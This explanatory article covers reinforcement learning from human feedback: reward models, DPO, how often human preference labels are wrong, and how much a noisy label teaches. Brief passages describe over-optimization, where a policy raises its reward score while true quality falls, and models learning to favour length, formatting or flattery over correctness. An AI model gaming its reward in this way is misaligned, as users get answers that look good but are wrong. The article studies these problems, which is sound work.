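# Weak and noisy human feedback: how much it teaches a language model, and whether it teaches more than style

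## How human judgements are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but predicting internet text is a different aim from following an instruction well, and nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how good an answer is. People can, however, pick which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Each recorded choice is called a preference label, and developers use large collections of these labels in place of a formula.

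*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) estimates that 20 to 40% of the labels in the data developers use are wrong. This raises the question of whether feedback that is only slightly better than chance can improve a model at all. A separate question is whether the trained model, if people do prefer it, has become better at anything besides presentation.

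### From a choice to a label

The modern form of the method started with simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of a robot or game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. In some domains people found comparing easier than giving a numerical score. A judge also only has to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it. For example, about an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

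Five years later OpenAI used the same idea to turn GPT-3, its large pretrained model, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the resulting model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each of which is one preference label.

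In an invented example, a labeller compares two answers to the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" Answer A explains in two plain sentences that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and that we see more or less of that half as the Moon goes round the Earth. Answer B has a heading, three neat bullet points and a confident closing line, but it wrongly attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses. The labeller picks A. The label used in training contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not her reason for choosing.

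Some projects collect more than a choice between two answers. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes early work at Anthropic in which labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, though the training still reduced each mark to a plain choice. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative, so a label can be good even when both answers are wrong.

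### Through a reward model

In RLHF the label first goes to a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. It usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new last layer. Since the labels contain choices and no numbers, something has to connect the two, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge chooses A over B is then

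$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

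Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the reward model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the untrained reward model gives both Moon answers the same score. The loss on this label is 0.69. It would fall to 0.13 if A led by two points and rise to 2.13 if B did, so training pushes A's score up and B's down. If the labeller had picked B, training would have pushed the scores just as hard in the opposite direction. The loss has no term for the possibility that she was wrong.

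In the next stage the language model being trained, which the literature calls the policy, answers fresh prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ towards

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and $\beta$ sets how heavily any difference is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons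 for the penalty: it keeps the policy to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring replies. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimization, which means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

In this stage, the reward model judges every answer and no labeller takes part. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for it, none of which had human labels. So if the reward model has learned a bias from the earlier labels, it applies that bias to thousands of answers that no person has read.

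### Directly into the policy

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

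$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no reward model:

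$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each term of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit score. It is high for answers that training has made more probable.

One gradient step on the Moon label makes answer A more probable and answer B less so. The step is scaled by a weight that depends on how badly the implicit scores currently order the pair. At the start, the policy and the starting model are identical, so all the implicit scores are zero and every label gets a weight of one half. Later, the weight is near zero for a pair that the policy already orders as the label does, and near one for a pair that it strongly orders the other way. Rafailov and colleagues report that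 without this weighting the language model can degenerate.

The weighting causes a problem when labels are unreliable, because a mislabelled pair looks exactly like a hard pair that the policy has yet to learn, and so also gets a large weight. This is one reason researchers have since proposed corrected versions of the loss. The reward-model loss has the same problem, since both methods fit the same formula to the same choices.

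### Two kinds of mistake

Label accuracy is the share of preference labels that pick the better answer by a stated standard. Random guessing gives 50%. The noise rate is the share that pick the worse answer, so labels with 55% accuracy have a 45% noise rate. The standard has to be stated because a label can be right by one standard and wrong by another. It may be an answer key, an expert's verdict or, in some experiments, a "gold" reward model whose scores the experimenters define as correct, as Gao and colleagues do.

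What a model can learn from a set of labels depends on both their accuracy and whether the mistakes have anything in common. If the labeller knows that A is the right account of the Moon's phases but clicks on B by accident, she makes a random error, which has nothing to do with what the answers contain and makes no other error more likely. If she skims both answers and picks B because its heading and bullet points make it look more thorough, she makes a systematic error, which she and her colleagues will tend to repeat on other prompts.

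Two judges with the same accuracy can train a model to prefer different things. One judge always knows which answer is better but picks the wrong one at random in 40% of pairs. Another can't tell which is better and always picks the longer answer, which is the better one in 60% of pairs. Both are right 60% of the time. The first judge's errors cancel out over enough labels, so the model can learn to prefer the better answer. A model trained on the second judge's labels learns to prefer longer answers, and collecting ten times as many labels would only strengthen that preference.

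Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a judge makes a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two answers grows, but real people make mistakes at some constant rate even on obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so predicted accuracy never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. This adjustment does not correct for biases that judges share. Lambert lists several found in preference data, which favour long answers, certain formatting, answers that flatter or agree with the user, and answers with an appealing opening. He notes that some of these come from human tendencies that nobody would think to mention in the instructions to labellers.

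### Style and substance

Several of those leanings concern style, meaning how an answer is presented, through its length, formatting, tone and apparent confidence. Substance means correctness, completeness and doing the task the user set. In the Moon example, answer A is stronger on substance and answer B on style. A rough way to separate the two is to imagine both answers rewritten in the same plain prose. Any remaining difference is one of substance, and the Moon answers would still differ greatly because one explanation is true and the other is false.

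Most real pairs are less tidy. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert gives two replies to a request to explain RLHF, both from Tülu 3, a family of openly released models. The version before preference training wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version after DPO wrote a longer reply with numbered points, bold headings and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two replies to be similar, and by the rewriting test they differ mostly in style.

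But a reader who wants to know what RLHF is used for will find it faster in the second reply. If clarity is part of what makes an answer useful, the layout is more than "mere" style. A reader who wanted three sentences, however, is worse off. Lambert holds that style is bound up with the information and has value in its own right. People therefore disagree about where style ends and substance begins, and any claim that training improved "only style" depends partly on how the person making it separates the two. Still, no reasonable definition of substance would include the false account of the Moon's phases.

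### What a win rate can show

Researchers most often report the result of preference training as a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a comparison model's answer to the same prompt. If the comparison model is the one training started from, a win rate of 50% means the judge saw no overall improvement. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

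A win rate helps show whether weak feedback works. If a model trained on 55%-accurate labels beats its starting point clearly more than half the time, it has learned something from the labels that the judge likes. The win rate does not identify what that is, because a win on accuracy counts the same as a win on bullet points. A judge who shares the labellers' leanings will also reward the model for having learned them. If such a judge favours answers like B, the model can raise its win rate by presenting false claims about the Moon more attractively.

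New judges are only a partial check on whether a model has learned more than style. Ouyang and colleagues had a separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, compare the models, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That is good evidence that the model had not just fitted the quirks of particular contractors, but weak evidence about style, because strangers can share a taste for thorough-looking answers. With artificial judges, the evaluation can be even less independent of the training. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model supplies the correct labels, which the experimenters then corrupt, and the same model is used to calculate the win rate. They had trained it on people's preferences, so any bias towards style it absorbed is treated as correct in both the original labels and the evaluation.

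Separating style from substance requires measuring something other than which answer people prefer. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers mark whether a model made things up. GPT-3 did so 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%, a gain in substance that the win rate could not have established. But labellers' preference for a model doesn't guarantee that it is more truthful. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers even to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, yet it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model's answers are true.

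## How often human judgements are right

The estimate that 20 to 40% of preference labels are wrong is based on a table of noise rates that Gao and colleagues compiled from earlier work. The table lists a rate of 19 to 37% for human judges on MT-Bench, a chatbot test. The study cited for that rate measured how often fairly expert judges disagreed with each other, and it had no ground truth. Gao and colleagues, however, attribute the labels to crowd workers and define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as an expert's verdict.

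### Where the 19 to 37% comes from

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people compare six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than average crowd workers. Judges could pick either answer or call a tie. The chance that two randomly chosen judges gave the same verdict on the same question was 81% without ties, where guessing would give 50%, and 63% with ties, where guessing would give 33%. The corresponding disagreement rates were 19% and 37%.

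The table's figure of 15 to 34% for AI judges on MT-Bench is also a rate of disagreement with human judges. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time with ties excluded and 66% with ties included.

If one of two answers really is better and two judges choose differently, exactly one judge is wrong. So disagreement on 19% of pairs accounts for only 9.5 percentage points of the average judge's noise rate. The rest comes from pairs on which both judges were wrong, which can't be found by counting disagreements.

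The 37% disagreement rate is an even poorer measure of error. Neither judge called a tie in 479 of the 721 comparisons behind it, and the judges picked opposite winners in about 90 of those, or about 13% of all 721. In the remaining disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other named a winner, which may only mean that the answers were close.

### Crowd workers and experts

Zheng and colleagues also collected votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The visitors and the graduate students judged different pairs of answers, but GPT-4 judged both sets. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time and with the students 85% of the time, which gives no sign that the crowd is much noisier. The comparison is loose because the visitors asked their own questions and saw a different mix of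 chatbots, and because GPT-4 can make the same mistakes as a crowd.

Experts do not always agree more often than this. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers had deliberately made the pairs close by discarding visibly flawed reports and keeping the best two for each question, because a model learns little from an obvious choice. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three PhD students judge 300 pairs of shorter answers in Chinese, with ties allowed, and the students agreed 77 to 80% of the time.

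| Study | Judges | Material | Agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Chatbot answers, ties left out | 81% | 50% |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same | Chatbot answers, ties counted | 63% | 33% |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 PhD students | Chatbot answers in Chinese, ties counted | 77–80% | 33% |
| Lv and colleagues | 16 people with a master's or higher | Research reports, no ties | 71.4% | 50% |

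The differences between rows depend on how close the pairs were and how ties were treated, as well as on how skilled the judges were, so the table is not a ranking of judges.

### From agreement to accuracy

Getting from agreement to accuracy takes some assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that each judge finds it with the same probability $p$, and that one judge's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

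$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The equation also has the solution $1-p$, because judges who are usually wrong agree as often as judges who are usually right, so we have to assume that people do better than chance. Agreement of 71.4% then implies accuracy of about 83%, and the 81% on MT-Bench implies about 89%. A majority vote of three judges who are each 83% accurate would be right about 92% of the time.

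Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels, and conclude that their best model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But they score the model against the majority verdict of three experts. If the experts' errors are independent, a perfect judge would match that verdict 92% of the time, which leaves far more room for improvement.

Many studies report agreement as kappa, which rescales it so that chance-level agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. With two options chosen equally often, kappa is $2a-1$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$ under the assumptions above. Lv and colleagues report a kappa of 0.428 overall, 0.503 for questions about law and regulation, and 0.348 for the arts. The law and arts figures would correspond to accuracies of about 85% and 79%.

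Some pairs are much easier to judge than others. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of pairs when the two chatbots were closely matched, and on nearly all of them when one chatbot was far better. When difficulty varies, the same rate of agreement implies lower accuracy. In the extreme case, the experts in the research-report study would all be right on 43% of pairs and guess at random on the other 57%. They would still agree 71.4% of the time, but their accuracy would also be 71.4%. If the experts do no worse than chance on any pair and make their mistakes independently, their accuracy is between 71% and 83%.

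### Mistakes that judges share

If judges tend to make the same mistakes, accuracy can fall below that range. Suppose that on one pair in five, every judge prefers a polished but wrong answer. On the other pairs, the judges err independently, at a rate that keeps overall agreement at 71.4%. Their overall accuracy is then about 61%. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish them from judges who are right 83% of the time.

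Strict instructions can also produce agreement without accuracy. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a case in which UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to make their labellers agree, and succeeded. But few viewers would accept their scheme, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

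The same doubt applies to AI judges. In the study by Jin and colleagues, six language models agreed with each other on 90 to 96% of pairs, compared with 77 to 80% for the three students. The models may be more careful, or they may have picked up the same tastes from similar training data. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone.

### Pairs with no better answer

For some prompts, accuracy has no clear meaning. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They took 50 prompts with ten pairs of answers each and had 25 people judge every pair, which gave 12,500 labels. Most datasets have only about three labels per item. The judges often disagreed, and on some pairs their ratings were spread almost evenly from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other.

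The formula's result is easy to misread here. If 60% of people prefer metaphor A, 40% prefer B, and nobody ever makes a slip, two random people agree 52% of the time. The formula converts this to 60% "accuracy", but that is just the size of the majority, and the other 40% have made no mistake.

A split in opinion is hard to notice with only three labels. When opinion divides 60 to 40, three random people will still all agree 28% of the time, and their label will look as certain as one everybody would agree on. Training a model on the majority label then teaches it to serve the larger group and treats the smaller group's taste as noise.

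### The same person twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often contradict their own ratings, because people who are asked for an opinion will give one whether or not they have one. Stable differences in taste would not explain this inconsistency. The paper reports 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot replies that people scored on a 100-point scale, in which one person scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

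Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference, usually because the exchange was as trivial as that greeting. In another 14, the rater probably formed an opinion on the spot and weighed different considerations each time. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced or evasive, and one person scored it 87 and later 54.

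These cases show that people can contradict themselves badly, but not how often they do, because the researchers selected them for the size of the gap. The paper also reports that across PRISM, 136 of 683 closely similar pairs (19.9%) differed in score by 15 points or more. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, and in the rest the rater may have had a good reason to score different text differently. An appendix reports about 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of pairs, so neither figure is a dependable rate of self-contradiction. Scores also vary more easily than choices, since a person who scores a reply 87 and later 54 may prefer it to the alternative both times.

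Changes of wording can have a similar effect. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. No request appeared twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. The rate is rough because there were only three pairs and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent.

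Zheng and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about choices between two answers. When a human judge on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the judge GPT-4's verdict. The judges called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%, so about a third of these choices were not firmly held. Some of the judges willing to switch may have noticed a real mistake of their own, and others may have given in to a confident explanation.

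Properly measuring how consistently each rater judges the same item would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between, and calculate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Few datasets let researchers check this afterwards, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice and, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, the records do not reliably identify the rater.

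### Did filtering raters change 18.6% of labels?

Removing inconsistent raters can reverse the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful, but the details of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper support a lower rate of reversal than the 18.6% of PluriHarms requests reported in their abstract. A rate of 18.6% would make a large share of labels depend on who happened to be in the pool.

Li and colleagues measure inconsistency by grouping requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than by repeating items. They divide the variance of a person's scores within a theme by the variance for random groups of the same person's scores, and count a ratio well below 1 as consistent. But they wrote their requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, so two requests on one theme can deserve very different scores. A careful rater who gives a mild privacy request 10 and a serious one 90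 looks inconsistent by this measure.

To test how rater consistency affects labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from the full pool, from its more consistent half, and from its less consistent half. Each time, they took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. According to an appendix, using only the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The abstract's figure matches only the sum of the two results, which is 28 requests, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half of the raters therefore seems to have changed about one label in nine.

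The majority labels on these requests were also unusually easy to reverse, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a small shift in scores can change the majority. Without an answer key, nobody knows whether the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The less consistent raters also scored requests 13 points lower on average. This is more troubling for training, because collecting more labels from such raters would not remove their lean towards calling requests harmless. Part of the link between consistency and scores may come from how consistency was measured, because someone who rates almost everything in a theme near the top of the scale has little room to vary.

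### Why judges disagree

Disagreement has several causes, which call for different remedies. Kraus and Kroll separate noise, which comes from errors and unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from real differences between people. They expect the balance between the two to depend on the task. If two people count the words in a document differently, at least one of them has made a mistake, but people who disagree about whether a remark is sexist may both have understood the task.

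Carelessness is the simplest cause of wrong judgements. One rater in PRISM gave a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the rater gave the 47 without reading the reply. Clearer instructions and shorter tasks reduce such mistakes, and extra labels average out the rest.

People often disagree about which of two answers is better when the two are almost equally good, but mistakes in these cases do less damage. A model that learns to prefer the slightly worse of two research reports has lost little. A noise rate counts this mistake the same as choosing a false answer over a true one, so two datasets with equal noise rates can contain very different amounts of harmful error.

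Developers can't separate differences of taste and values from error just by knowing who the raters are. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse rated requests as more harmful, while more educated people rated them as less harmful. But the demographic and psychological traits the researchers measured explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. The remaining disagreement isn't necessarily noise, since people with similar backgrounds can hold different values.

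### Tasks the judge cannot check

The most serious errors come from judges who cannot tell which answer is right. Someone who has never learned why the Moon has phases can read two explanations carefully and still have to guess. Labels produced by guessing contain no information about correctness. Judges who instead pick the answer that sounds more expert may usually agree and still be wrong more than half the time.

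None of the studies above checked its human judges against an answer key, but Zheng and colleagues did check GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders, which made 20 tests. With the standard instructions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. It did so even on a problem it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the answers it was shown misled it. The failures fell to 6 when they told GPT-4 to work out its own solution before judging, and to 3 when they had it generate the solution separately and then showed it that solution as a reference.

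This is a tiny test of a 2023 model, and people may fail differently. But it shows that overall agreement is a poor guide to accuracy on hard questions. If errors were independent, the agreement rates on MT-Bench would imply that GPT-4 was about 94% accurate and the human judges 89%, yet GPT-4 failed most of the mathematics tests.

Agreement between judges is also a poor measure of their accuracy when they are close to chance. Two independent judges with 55% accuracy agree 50.5% of the time, and reliably distinguishing that from the 50% expected from coin-tossing would take about 40,000 comparisons. With an answer key, about 400 judgements would be enough to tell 55% accuracy from 50%. Measuring how well people judge hard tasks therefore requires questions whose answers someone already knows.

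## How much information a noisy label carries

Suppose a judge is right 55% of the time on some kind of question, according to an answer key. If her mistakes are random and equally likely on every label, 100 of her labels carry about as much information as one perfect label. Systematic mistakes can reduce the information far more, and some can't be overcome by collecting more labels.

### The value of one label

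Information theory treats the judge as a noisy channel. The message is which of two answers is better, and the label transmits it correctly with probability $p$. If neither answer was more likely to be better beforehand, there is one bit of uncertainty before the label. Afterwards the chosen answer is better with probability $p$, and the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

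The label therefore carries $1-H(p)$ bits. A label that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.007 bits, so it takes at least 138 such labels to supply the one bit needed to determine which answer in a pair is better. A label carries less if one answer was already favoured. If earlier evidence gives A a 90% chance of being the better answer, the same label adds 0.0026 bits.

A reward model, however, has to learn what makes answers better in general, and it can do that without determining which answer is better in any particular pair. Suppose that when only one of two answers shows its working, that answer is better 60% of the time. Perfect labels would favour it in 60% of such pairs. A judge who is right 55% of the time picks it when it is better and she is right, or when it is worse and she is wrong, so she picks it in $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 51\%$ of them.

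Random error has shrunk the lead over an even split from ten percentage points to one. In general, labeling with accuracy $p$ multiplies the lead by $2p-1$, which is 0.1 when $p$ is 55%. A share based on $n$ labels still varies by chance by about $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, so detecting a lead one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many labels. A developer would need about 100 perfect labels, or 10,000 at 55% accuracy, for the lead to be twice the chance variation. A label of accuracy $p$ is therefore worth about $(2p-1)^2$ of a perfect one.

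| Label accuracy | Bits per label, at most | Worth as a share of a perfect label | Labels that do the work of one perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

Near chance, $1-H(p)$ is about $0.72\,(2p-1)^2$, so the two measures fall together. Halving a judge's lead over guessing quadruples the number of labels needed.

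Both formulas give 45% accuracy the same value as 55%, because a judge who is usually wrong is informative to anyone who knows to reverse her choices. Preference training doesn't reverse them, so it would push the model towards the worse answers.

The formulas also assume that $p$ is the same for every pair, which is rarely true of people. This variation can help the developer if judges admit when they are guessing. Suppose a judge knows the answer for one pair in ten and tosses a coin for the rest, so she is right 55% of the time. If she marks her guesses, the developer can discard them and keep ten perfect labels from every hundred pairs. If she doesn't, the hundred labels together are worth one perfect label. Real judges are not so neatly split between knowing and guessing, but the example is a good argument for offering a "can't tell" button.

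### Majority votes

Asking several weak judges about the same pair and taking the majority vote improves accuracy, but slowly. If the judges are independent and each is right 55% of the time, three votes raise accuracy to only 57.5%, and 11 votes to about 63%. With 101 judges, the expected number of correct votes is 55.6, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right (at least 51 correct votes) about 84% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 270 judges.

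Now suppose a wrong answer is polished enough to sway every judge slightly, so that each judge is right only 45% of the time on this pair. Adding judges then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of 101 judges would be right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time.

A developer who knows only the average accuracy can't tell these situations apart. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on four-fifths of pairs and 35% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the same thing tends to mislead them all. Their average is still 55%. A majority vote of 101 such judges gets about 78% of pairs right, not much below the 84% for judges who are right 55% of the time on every pair. But adding judges can't raise the vote's accuracy above 80%, because the vote settles on the wrong answer for the last fifth of pairs.

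Agreement rates make the problem harder to see. Two of these judges would agree on 52.5% of pairs, while two judges who are 55% accurate on every pair and err independently would agree on 50.5%. So a developer who selects judges for agreement would favor the ones who share a weakness.

### Many judges on one pair, or one judge on many

A developer with a fixed number of labels $N$ can spread them over as many pairs as possible or collect $k$ votes on each of fewer pairs. In the example of answers that show their working, if the developer keeps every vote, the variance of the estimated lead is roughly proportional to

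$$\frac{1}{N}\left(k + \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2} - 1\right).$$

One vote per pair is always best for this purpose, but how much repeated votes increase the variance depends on label accuracy. At 55% accuracy, three votes per pair increase it by only 2%, since nearly all of it comes from the judges' errors, and doubling it takes 101 votes per pair. At 90%, three votes per pair more than double the variance, because the extra votes mostly repeat the first.

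Reducing the votes to a single majority label loses more information. Three votes that are each 55% accurate become one label that is 57.5% accurate, which by the $(2p-1)^2$ rule carries as much information as 2.2 of the original votes. Training on all three votes avoids that loss.

Collecting repeated votes on the same pair is a better use of the budget than labeling new pairs when that particular pair matters, as in a test set that developers will use for years. Repeated votes also make sense when good prompts or answers are scarce, or when a developer wants to learn which pairs judges disagree on. For ordinary training data, a model usually learns more from new pairs. Neither approach removes a mistake that all the judges share.

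Better judges may also be worth a much higher price. By the $(2p-1)^2$ rule, one label from an expert who is 90% accurate is worth 64 from a labeller who is 55% accurate. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) derive two rules for buying labels from mixed sources, both of which favour the source that offers the most for its price. For ordinary classification errors, one expert label is worth about 24 of the weaker labels under the rule based on their performance guarantee, and 8 under the rule based on the least damage that noise must do. The exchange rate is uncertain, but an expert who charges five times as much per label is good value by any of these rules.

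### Learning a rule from flipped labels

Voting is meant to correct each label before training. The classical theory shows that this is unnecessary if the errors are random. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied how to learn a rule that sorts examples into yes and no. For preference labels, each example would be a prompt with two answers, and "yes" would mean that the first answer is better.

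They assume that each label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, independently of the example and of the other labels, and that $\eta$ is below one half. If a rule is wrong on a share $d$ of examples, it disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule disagrees with the noisy labels least often, at the noise rate $\eta$. With 45% noise, it disagrees with 45% of the labels, while a rule that is wrong on 10% of examples disagrees with 46%. Given enough labels, a learner can detect this one-point difference and choose the better rule without knowing which labels are wrong.

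How many labels are enough follows from a standard limit on chance variation, Hoeffding's inequality. To choose among $M$ candidate rules and end up, with probability at least $1-\delta$, with one that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of examples, it is sufficient to have

$$n = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

labels. With 45% noise, a million candidate rules, a tolerance of 10% and 95% confidence, this is about 350,000 labels. A billion candidate rules would take only about 490,000, since the number of rules enters through a logarithm. Later work refined the formula. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that the number needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, and that the squared penalty for noise can't be improved much.

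Noise therefore increases the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy. But van Rooyen and Williamson show that, in the usual case, error falls with the square root of the number of labels whether they are clean or noisy, so four times as many labels halve it. These results don't cover computing time. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be intractable even for very simple kinds of rule, and training a neural network is not guaranteed to find it.

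The learner does not need to know the noise rate in advance. The true rule disagrees with the labels at exactly that rate, so the lowest disagreement rate among all the candidate rules is an estimate of it. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with an upper bound of one quarter on the noise rate, tests it against a sample, and raises it to three-eighths, seven-sixteenths and so on until a bound passes.

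All this depends on the errors being random. Learning fails at much lower noise rates if an adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. For most kinds of rule, no method can succeed when the share of corrupted examples is as large as the error the learner is willing to accept. So a learner aiming for 10% error can cope with 45% random noise but not with an adversary who controls 10% of the data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) broadly distinguishes benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise. Human judges fall somewhere in between, because they don't choose their mistakes to do damage but do make more of them on some kinds of pair than on others.

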